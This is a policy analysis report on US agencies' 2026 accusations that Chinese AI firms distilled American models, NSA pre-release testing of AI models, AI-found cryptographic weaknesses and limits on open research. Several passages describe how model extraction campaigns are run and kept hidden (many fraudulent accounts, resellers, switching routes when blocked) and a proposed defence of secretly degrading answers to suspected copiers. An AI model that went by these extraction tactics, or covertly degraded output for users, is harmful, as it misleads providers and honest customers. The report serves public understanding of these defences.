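The NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They also alleged that the companies had spread their requests across many accounts and used resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but called it the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

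The table sets their claims beside the figures for Claude that Anthropic gave in February and June 2026.

| Company | What the agencies alleged | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Copying since late 2024 to train R1 and V3 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Copying since mid-2025, including for Kimi K2 and K3 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Copying in late 2025 to improve M2 | Over 13 million |
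| Alibaba | Copying in late 2025 to improve its models | Over 28.8 million, all in April to June 2026 |
| StepFun | Copying from late 2025 to early 2026 to improve Step 4 | No figure |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens by mid-2026 | No figure |

The agencies said the copying likely took place with "Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offered this as an inference and presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the copying. The government could have known about the copying without ordering or approving it.

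The agencies made three recommendations to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious use. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a personal subscription that handles as much traffic as a large business.
2. Subtly change the answers given to suspected copiers, so that training on them is less useful.
3. Share information with other AI companies, cloud providers and resellers, because a campaign spread across several services may look small to each of them.

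The third recommendation partly describes what the labs already do. Anthropic was sharing technical evidence with other labs, cloud providers and authorities by February 2026. But SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who would organise wider sharing among competitors or what legal protection those competitors would have.

### Dates that do not fit

Part of the advisory's list of copied models cannot be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. SemiAnalysis dates V3 to December 2024, and R1 followed in January 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 according to the blogger syhya (2025), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. Neither model could have helped to train the original R1 or V3, and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period in which the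 agencies say the copying took place.

The other Claude models on the list also came out after R1, as did the Gemini and Grok models. That leaves mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o as possible teachers for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model when DeepSeek was developing R1, although the agencies wrote that DeepSeek was seeking reasoning abilities.

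The agencies may have made an honest mistake. DeepSeek released new versions of V3 throughout 2025, so it could have used GPT-5 for a later one, and the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one paragraph. If so, DeepSeek did copy the models, but the agencies gave the wrong dates or purpose. The error would still matter because the agencies presented DeepSeek as the earliest case and used that case to challenge the company's claims about cost.

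They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure is incomplete, and DeepSeek's technical report had already excluded earlier research and experiments from it. But the answers may have been cheap. At the illustrative price above, 150,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2,250. The large expense was developing the American models, and DeepSeek would not have had to pay for that.

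The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI expected other organisations to adapt, making their own decisions about its safety. Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it, so it does not belong in a list of restricted models. The list also includes one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana".

The dates barely allow for the claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, as Gordon reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026). By then, Fable 5 had been available for about 18 days. At the rate Anthropic alleged for Alibaba, roughly 640,000 exchanges a day,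 Moonshot could have collected more than 11 million. That would be plenty for a last round of fine-tuning, but Fable 5 came out too late to explain most of K3's training.

### What the labs had already reported

American accusations against DeepSeek began in January 2025. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of the evidence. A year later, OpenAI complained to American lawmakers about Chinese efforts to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

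Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified the companies from IP addresses and other technical records, and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. According to Euronext, Anthropic told two senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more accounts.

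These reports support the agencies' claim that copying was widespread, but differ from the agencies on who did most of it. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report. It may have taken far more from OpenAI, but OpenAI has not published a comparable figure. The agencies dated Alibaba's copying to late 2025, while the campaign in Anthropic's letter ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026, so these were probably two separate campaigns.

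The agencies probably took some of the advisory's claims from Anthropic, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation of what Anthropic reported. Both accounts describe prompts that asked a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, and both report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies must have had other sources too, since they listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but readers cannot tell which claims came from the labs and which from secret intelligence.

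A lab also sees only the questions and answers, not what a customer later does with them, so some of the traffic may have had nothing to do with training. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work. Anthropic's evidence against MiniMax is better than most because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public plans.

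Even if all 16 million exchanges became training data at 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.15% of the 11 trillion in the pretraining example. A small amount of excellent data can greatly improve a model, so this small share does not disprove the claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. To test that claim, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

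A later delay at a Chinese company offers some evidence that copying matters. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month and said it performed as well as models several times its size. If that is true, the company could still make progress by improving its designs.

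### Replies from China and from researchers

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had answered part of the charge a year earlier, when its researchers published a paper on R1 in *Nature*. They told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in its pretraining data would have included some text written by AI.

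China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the advisory came out. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many models, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the alleged false accounts.

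American critics have also pointed to a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American labs for training on their work without permission. Labs that defend such training as fair may find it awkward to call training on their models' answers theft. However, their customers, unlike most website readers, have agreed to terms that forbid training on those answers.

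Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected to the word "attack" in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He feared that people who know little about the technology would associate distillation, an ordinary research method, with crime, and he urged governments to be cautious about making policy against it. The White House has tried to avoid creating that association. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, its science and technology chief, accused Moonshot of copying Fable but said that "legitimate" distillation had a vital role in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

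### The MSS's warning about the same grey market

China's Ministry of State Security had warned about some of the same resellers three months before the American advisory. In a WeChat notice on 8 June 2026, it described "relay services" that give Chinese developers access to many Chinese and foreign models through a single connection. Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) reports that demand was growing because the services are cheap and convenient, and because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially serves users in mainland China.

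The American agencies were concerned about American models' answers reaching China, while China's Ministry of State Security worried about the data that Chinese developers sent abroad in their questions. A question to a coding model may include a company's unpublished software. The ministry wrote that some services stored such data without adequate encryption, and that it could be leaked or sold. It advised developers to use authorised platforms and protect their users' data.

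Both warnings are plausible. A reseller handles its customers' questions and the American model's answers, so a dishonest one could sell a Chinese company's secrets to a competitor and the answers to a developer looking for training data. Many of its customers may only want help with programming. Anthropic found that some networks mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones, which makes it harder for a lab to tell who is copying.

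The June notice also helps clarify what "awareness" means. It shows that Chinese state security knew developers were reaching American models through unofficial channels, but not that the ministry knew which companies were training on the answers. The notice cautioned developers rather than encouraging them. By September any Chinese official could also have read Anthropic's accusations in the news, so officials were almost certainly aware by then, which proves very little. Evidence that officials knew in late 2024, or helped the companies, would be much more significant.

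### Breach of contract or a counterintelligence matter

A company that breaks a lab's terms of use has broken a contract, and the lab can close its account or sue. The big American labs also forbid domestic rivals to train competing models on their models' outputs, but few people would expect the NSA to issue an advisory if an American start-up did so.

Anthropic argues that foreign copying is different because the copied models may lack safeguards and because foreign governments could use them for hacking, surveillance and military work. It also argues that distillation weakens export controls on chips by letting Chinese labs catch up with less computing power. CAISI's 2025 finding that a DeepSeek model was much easier to misuse than American ones fits the first argument, but it does not show that distillation was the cause, since a Chinese lab that trained its model from scratch could leave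 out the safeguards too.

The law gave the agencies little direct help. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Trade-secret law fits poorly because a lab shows its model's answers to every paying customer, though the model's hidden reasoning is closer to a secret. Economic espionage would be hard to prove. A jury convicted Ding of it in January 2026, but the judge overturned those convictions in August because the evidence did not show that he meant to benefit the Chinese state. Even if Chinese officials knew about the copying, that would not show what a company intended.

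The FBI has the clearest reason to be involved, since opening accounts with false identities could be fraud, whatever the customer's nationality. CISA's ordinary work includes helping companies recognise abuse of their systems. NSA's role is harder to justify from the advisory alone, because most of the alleged victims' products are commercial services rather than national security systems. NSPM-11 told the agency to help willing labs defend against malicious distillation, but a presidential instruction does not make every breach of contract espionage. Evidence that Chinese military or intelligence bodies were using the copied abilities would strengthen the case for NSA's involvement.

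The labs also have a commercial interest in the advisory. Cheap Chinese models compete with theirs, and a warning from three government agencies may do more than a complaint from Anthropic to deter customers from using the Chinese models.

### Secretly altered answers

The agencies' second recommendation, that companies alter the answers they give suspected copiers, could also affect customers who are wrongly suspected. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes are less thorough reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and variations in style. The company would not tell the customer, because a copier who knew about the change could move to another account.

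The last two changes may do little harm to an ordinary user, who still gets a correct answer. Less thorough reasoning is riskier, because a programmer might receive code that works in simple tests but fails in a rare case, without knowing that the company had deliberately reduced the quality of the service. The method is also close to a mild form of data poisoning, since the developer alters its own outputs to make them worse training data, although the agencies did not recommend giving false answers.

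eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals as model copying, so a high volume of requests does not by itself prove that a customer is copying. If a company with 10 million customers wrongly suspected one in a thousand, it would give worse answers to 10,000 honest customers. They could not appeal the decision because they would not know about it.

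Researchers are particularly likely to trigger the alarms. To measure a model's abilities, they send it thousands of similar questions in a short time and may ask it to explain each step. They also use models to grade other models' answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the frontier labs, describes copiers who ask a model to explain its grading in detail, which a careful researcher would also do.

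Suppose a university tests a model that would normally solve 400 of 500 problems. With less thorough reasoning, the model might solve only 350, and the researchers would publish a score of 70% instead of 80%. A second team whose account had not aroused suspicion would get the higher score, and neither team would know why the results differed. The mistake could be more serious in a safety test, where a weakened model might fail at a dangerous task that the normal version could complete.

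The agencies recognised part of this problem and recommended telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. That protects researchers the company already knows, but a student with a personal account, or a critic who prefers not to tell a lab about an investigation, may get no warning. Registering would not fully solve this, because Anthropic has found that copiers often exploit programmes for universities and security researchers to open false accounts.

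Altered answers may also work worst against the most capable copiers. The agencies wrote that Chinese companies already test answers for such defences and switch to another route when a lab blocks them, which ordinary customers don't do. A lab could instead limit the number of requests or ask a customer it suspects to prove who they are. Copiers would notice these measures and try to get around them, but an honest customer who was wrongly suspected could object and have the mistake corrected.

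## The NSA's classified tests of unreleased models

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA a formal part in testing American AI models before their release. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then choose to let officials examine those models for up to 30 days. The order creates no power to block a release, but the press reported in December 2026 that officials had asked labs to stop some of their research and had held back several models.

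### What led to the order

The order followed months of debate inside the administration about how to handle advanced AI, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. In the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" of AI companies but accepted that more capable models raised new national security problems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

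Trump did not name any model or incident in the order. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model and the kind the agency would now have to judge. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, arguing that the company's tools threatened national security, and had been trying since February to cut it off. Within weeks, Anthropic was also a likely subject of the NSA's tests.

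### The order step by step

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. It has five steps:

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Can the lab refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | Officials build a classified test of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | No, it has no part in this |
| 2. Designation | Models above a threshold become "covered frontier models" | The NSA director | No, but it can withhold an unreleased model |
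| 3. Government access | Officials examine a covered model for up to 30 days | The lab | Yes |
| 4. Trusted partners | Selected organisations get the model early | The lab and the government together | Yes |
| 5. Release | The lab puts the model on the market | The lab | Not applicable |

The wording of the second step is unclear. The order requires officials to determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Its literal meaning is that the director only sets the threshold, but eWeek and other commentators took it to mean that the director also decides which models exceed it. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others, but does not need their agreement.

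Civilian testers have a smaller role. Officials must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, when they design the system. CAISI, the NIST centre that already tested models for dangerous abilities, does not appear in the order.

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The benchmark also would not show whether somebody had poisoned the model's training data or planted a backdoor, because it measures what a model can do when testers ask.

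The 30 days end when the lab plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The order does not specify how long the partners should have exclusive access. They are meant to use the model for defence. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Designation can therefore mean that defenders should get a model early, as well as that officials should worry about it.

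### One model goes through the system

Suppose a lab finishes training a model called Heron in August and plans to give it to a few outside organisations on 15 October. The lab asks the government whether Heron is covered and lets the NSA run the benchmark. The real benchmark is secret, so the numbers here are invented. The NSA gives Heron 200 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web server and writing a program that exploits it. The threshold is 120 solved tasks. Heron solves 112 with one hour per task and 131 with ten hours per task.

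Whether Heron is covered therefore depends on how long the testers let it work. Ten hours is reasonable, since a patient attacker could let it work that long, but a lab that does not know the rule cannot predict the result from its own tests. The lab may not even learn Heron's score, because the order requires officials to share assessments only "as appropriate".

The director decides that Heron is covered, and the lab gives officials access from 15 September. Over the next 30 days the officials study it, and the lab and the government agree on the first partners: a bank, a water company and a security firm. On 15 October the partners start using Heron to look for flaws in their own systems.

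The bank and the water company soon find the same flaw in a program they both use. They report it to a Treasury-led clearinghouse that the order also creates. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, describes the clearinghouse as a hub for coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse confirms the flaw and works with the program's developers on a patch, so the developers don't have to deal with two separate reports.

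In December the lab releases Heron to the public without needing anyone's approval. If officials had become alarmed on 10 October, they could have asked the lab to wait, but the lab could have refused under the order.

A real case could be more complicated. The 30-day limit applies only to covered models, so the order sets no deadline for the first assessment. Labs also keep fine-tuning their models until release. If this lab improved Heron's programming skills in November, the score of 131 would be for an older and perhaps weaker version.

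If the test tasks were published, developers could train their models on them, which would make the scores meaningless, and criminals could exploit any tasks based on real, unrepaired flaws. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible or whether the director has treated competing companies alike.

The NSA's own hackers might also want to use Heron. A model good enough at finding flaws to be covered by the order could help them break into foreign systems, and the NSA would have it weeks before almost anyone else. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure but does not define them. A lab concerned about this use would have to negotiate the limits itself.

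### Access to "all" models

Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August. That month, DiMolfetta reported, the NSA's deputy director expressed a wish for access to "all" models. This sounds broader than the order, which provides for access only to covered models. The difference may be small in practice, since the NSA cannot know whether a model exceeds the threshold until it has tested it. If the agency saw only the models that companies considered dangerous, it would miss any that they had misjudged. But keeping access to models that scored below the threshold would go beyond what the order describes.

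The programme is hard to assess because the deputy director refused to name the companies taking part. Customers cannot tell whether a new model went through the tests, and a lab that stays out faces no public criticism for it. The secrecy may also make it easier for companies to join, because foreign customers might distrust a product that an American spy agency had handled before release.

### How voluntary the system is

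In June, Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that most of the system is voluntary but companies cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objecting that the NSA decides through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

Koopman also accepted the main reply, that a company can decline to hand over its model. Section 3(c) supports this, since it rules out reading the section to authorize any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. A lab whose model the NSA considers extremely dangerous could refuse all cooperation and release the model the next day without breaking the order.

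The objection applies mainly to models that have already been released. The NSA can test those as a customer, or download them if the weights are public. It needs the lab's help to run its benchmark on an unreleased model, and the order gives it no way to demand that help. A lab that doesn't want to take part in the programme can therefore avoid the label until launch, but perhaps not afterwards.

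The order attaches no penalty to the label, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the framework as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications". For example, a bank might refuse to buy a covered model that the government had not examined, or an insurer might charge the model's maker more. The Pentagon could also ask about participation when it awards contracts.

A lab that disagreed with the director would have difficulty suing. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The lab could try to sue under ordinary administrative law instead, but it would probably have to show that the label had legal consequences, which is hard when the order imposes no penalties. A company that lost customers because of the label might therefore have no case.

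Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 also gives labs only limited protection. It prevents officials from treating this section of the order as a licensing power, but it does not remove their powers under other laws. In the same month as the order, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Another law can therefore keep a model off the market even if the lab fully complies with the order.

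### CAISI's results and the Super Intelligence Force

News reports have also claimed that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. If so, the public would lose the part of American testing that outsiders can most easily check. Other researchers can repeat much of CAISI's work on Chinese open-weight models. They could not do that with unreleased American models, for which a published summary may be their only evidence.

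The intelligence agencies' role also grew in the second half of 2026, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force with a 120-day term. VandeHei, who calls it a task force, thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. No official has confirmed this.

The force wants labs to report incidents to the government. Executive Order 14409 does not require this, so a lab that received the demand would have to ask which law, if any, supported it. When the law requires a report, a company can usually see what it has to include and how officials may use it. If the demand is informal, the company has to guess, and may either hide an embarrassing failure or hand over more about its customers than it should. In October, NSA joined CAISI, CISA and others in issuing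 general advice on how organisations can prepare for and manage AI incidents.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

The NSA's most serious known dispute about AI research concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. When someone logs in to a bank, their computer and the bank's agree on a secret key, usually with a method that is easy to carry out and extremely hard to reverse. RSA, for example, depends on multiplying two large prime numbers. It is easy to work out that 33 is 3 times 11, but nobody knows a practical way to find the two primes behind a suitable number with more than 600 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography, also common, depends on a different problem.

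A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. NIST has therefore published post-quantum standards, which use mathematics that should resist such a machine. Governments and companies were planning to spend years switching to them.

The weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in their joint statement of 5 December affect some of the older methods but not the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected methods. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so a software patch cannot remove them and organisations have to replace the methods. The companies wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

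An encryption system can have a serious weakness and still be safe for the moment. Suppose the best known attack on a system takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to complete it. If a new idea cut the attack to 2<sup>100</sup> steps, the same computer would still need about 40,000 years. A second idea of similar power might cut it to 2<sup>80</sup> steps, which would take about two weeks. The first discovery would therefore be a good reason to start replacing the system, even though nobody could yet use it to read a message.

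### What the agencies told the public

The American government had issued its own warnings on 2 December. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a release in which the NSA advised those responsible for national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum methods. The NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together presented a "significant threat".

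The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement. They wrote that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The NSA also published instructions for finding and removing methods that the government does not approve, including some that websites commonly use. Private companies outside government work could ignore these instructions, as they could the NSA's guidance on training data.

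Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred the question to the NSA.

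Earlier that week, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Some readers wondered whether the NSA was referring to this research. Whitehouse said the two were "not in the same ballpark", and Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that they were unrelated.

The agencies' urgency and their reassurance can both be justified, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed that data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to switch to new encryption exceed the years until someone can break the old method. If a practical attack is ten years away and switching takes four years, a diplomatic report that must stay secret for 15 years is at risk, since 15 plus 4 is more than 10, but a bank password that its owner changes every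 year is not.

Organisations that knew about the discovery have responded at different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority British systems, but used the American advisory to call for urgent action towards it. An AI company that controls most of its own software can probably move faster than a hospital with 20-year-old equipment, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree about the danger.

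Some people outside the agencies were more alarmed. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Cloudflare was one of eight technology companies that publicly backed the government's call to switch. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quoted the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

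### What unnamed sources added

The claim that the NSA asked for research to stop comes from news reports and appears in none of these public statements. The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request, and two longer accounts followed a few days later.

VandeHei wrote in Axios that the labs and the administration had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. VandeHei did not know whether all three had agreed.

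Reuters had more detail, from two people it did not name. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's cryptography research effectively stopped in November. Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to one of the two people. The NSA was also considering three new rules and had shown its proposals to the companies:

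1. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
2. Companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods with commercial models.
3. The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions.

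The table compares the main claims with Executive Order 14409.

| Claim | Who made it | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| Officials asked labs to pause code-breaking research | VandeHei, naming no source, and two unnamed people in the Reuters report | Nothing on research, only on models |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Two unnamed people in the Reuters report | Nothing |
| The NSA may require clearances and a first look at findings | Two unnamed people in the Reuters report | Voluntary access to covered models, but not to research findings |
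| The NSA sometimes slows unreleased models | VandeHei, naming no source | Up to 30 days' access, if the lab agrees |
| The administration "rejected or pulled back several models" | VandeHei, naming no source | No power to reject a model |

The claim about a pause is fairly well supported. Three news organisations reported it within days, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming it on the record. Asked on a podcast about code-breaking research, he called it a "huge national security issue" and said the government had correctly decided that it should determine "who sees what when". Anthropic and OpenAI also acknowledged in their joint statement that they had closely consulted the government about what to disclose and when. These statements establish that the government influenced publication, but not that it halted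 the research itself.

There is much less evidence that the administration has rejected models. VandeHei does not name the models or the companies, give any dates, or describe the sources in general terms. The phrase could also cover very different events, such as officials persuading a lab to delay a launch, refusing to buy a model for the government, or objecting to a list of trusted partners. Fable 5 might count as a model "pulled back", but export controls caused its suspension, and Anthropic announced it.

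If VandeHei is right, the administration must have relied on other laws or on the labs' agreement, because the order gave it no power to reject anything. Some lab managers may have agreed because they share the officials' fears about theft. Labs also want government contracts and export licences, and the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic had shown that a dispute with the government could be expensive. A request from the NSA might therefore be hard to refuse, and unlike a formal order, it may leave the lab with no document to challenge in court.

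VandeHei called the NSA's involvement "smart, proactive thinking" and argued that no other federal agency had the skills to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. But the NSA's conflict of interest between attack and defence applies here too. If it sees every discovery first, it could delay a warning about one that helps it read foreign messages. In this case it did warn the public, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. However, it has not said which methods are weak, so most organisations cannot tell which of their systems to replace first.

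### Whether a pause would work

The main argument for a pause is that it gives banks and governments time to switch to a safer method. Spies have less to steal in the meantime if fewer people know how to attack the current method and fewer files describe the attack. The companies have already restricted access to their findings and decided not to publish how they made them.

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway, and that nobody could "maintain a monopoly over math". The companies made a milder version of this argument in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies added that people come to trust cryptographic systems when they survive repeated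 attempts to break them. On this view, a pause could leave defenders relying on methods whose faults they would otherwise have found.

Whether the pause is worthwhile depends largely on how far ahead the American labs are. One of Reuters' sources said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, Anthropic has used up about two-thirds of its lead. The pause may still help an organisation that can replace its cryptography in a few weeks, but most need years, which a pause of a few months can't give them.

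Pausing the research also protects written results better than the ability to produce them. The labs found the weaknesses with models they had already trained, and those models will still have that skill after the research stops. A foreign service that stole the weights could use the model to repeat the work, without the new safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are adding to their own systems.

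## What the agencies' involvement does to open research

AI researchers have long published their methods, shared models and moved between countries for work. Security agencies and the governments they advise now restrict some of this, with different amounts of evidence about the consequences:

| Country | Publishing and sharing | Movement of people | Evidence of the effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
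| United States | Free for federally funded basic research unless it is classified, but officials reportedly asked companies to pause some work | Export controls can bar foreign staff from a model | Surveys and publication records from an earlier campaign |
| Britain | Voluntary advice about foreign partners | Some foreign researchers need security approval | Very little |
| China | Draft licensing for the most advanced models, automatic for open releases | Some AI staff reportedly need permission to travel | Mostly press reports |

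The measures against DeepSeek in South Korea, Taiwan, Czechia and Australia affect open research less, because they apply mainly to government bodies and leave most researchers free to study the model.

### The American rule of 1985

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set American policy on secrecy in basic research. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from American laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open publication.

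The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) makes it policy that the products of fundamental research "remain unrestricted" as far as possible. If national security requires control, officials must classify the work, and they should consider this before they award the money. If a professor with a federal grant discovers a new way to poison training data, officials who find the result alarming can classify it or let the professor publish. They can't leave it unclassified and still restrict it as too sensitive to share.

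Officials have sometimes tried to restrict research without classifying it. Restrictions on unclassified military-funded research increased after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2008 the Pentagon told its agencies to stop imposing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. The article reports that a later Pentagon memo repeated that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for such restrictions.

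*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive contained a loophole. One obvious loophole is its exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", because Congress can pass new statutes. The defence law for 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign entities, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). The law limits whom researchers at those universities can work with, but not what they can publish.

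### Whether the rule covers frontier labs

NSDD-189 does not protect most of the work at frontier labs. It covers research that the federal government funds at "colleges, universities, and laboratories", whereas investors and customers pay for most of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. Unpublished weights and training methods clearly fall under that exclusion. A company's paper on data poisoning looks more like fundamental research, but the directive does not cover it without federal funding.

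American export regulations have a separate exemption that suits companies better. It covers research, whoever funds it, that the researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A lab could use this exemption for a paper, but not for a model whose weights it plans to keep private.

The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 also applied to the company's own employees if they were foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June barred any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", from accessing Fable 5 or a second model, Mythos 5. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco would have needed a licence to study a model they had helped to train.

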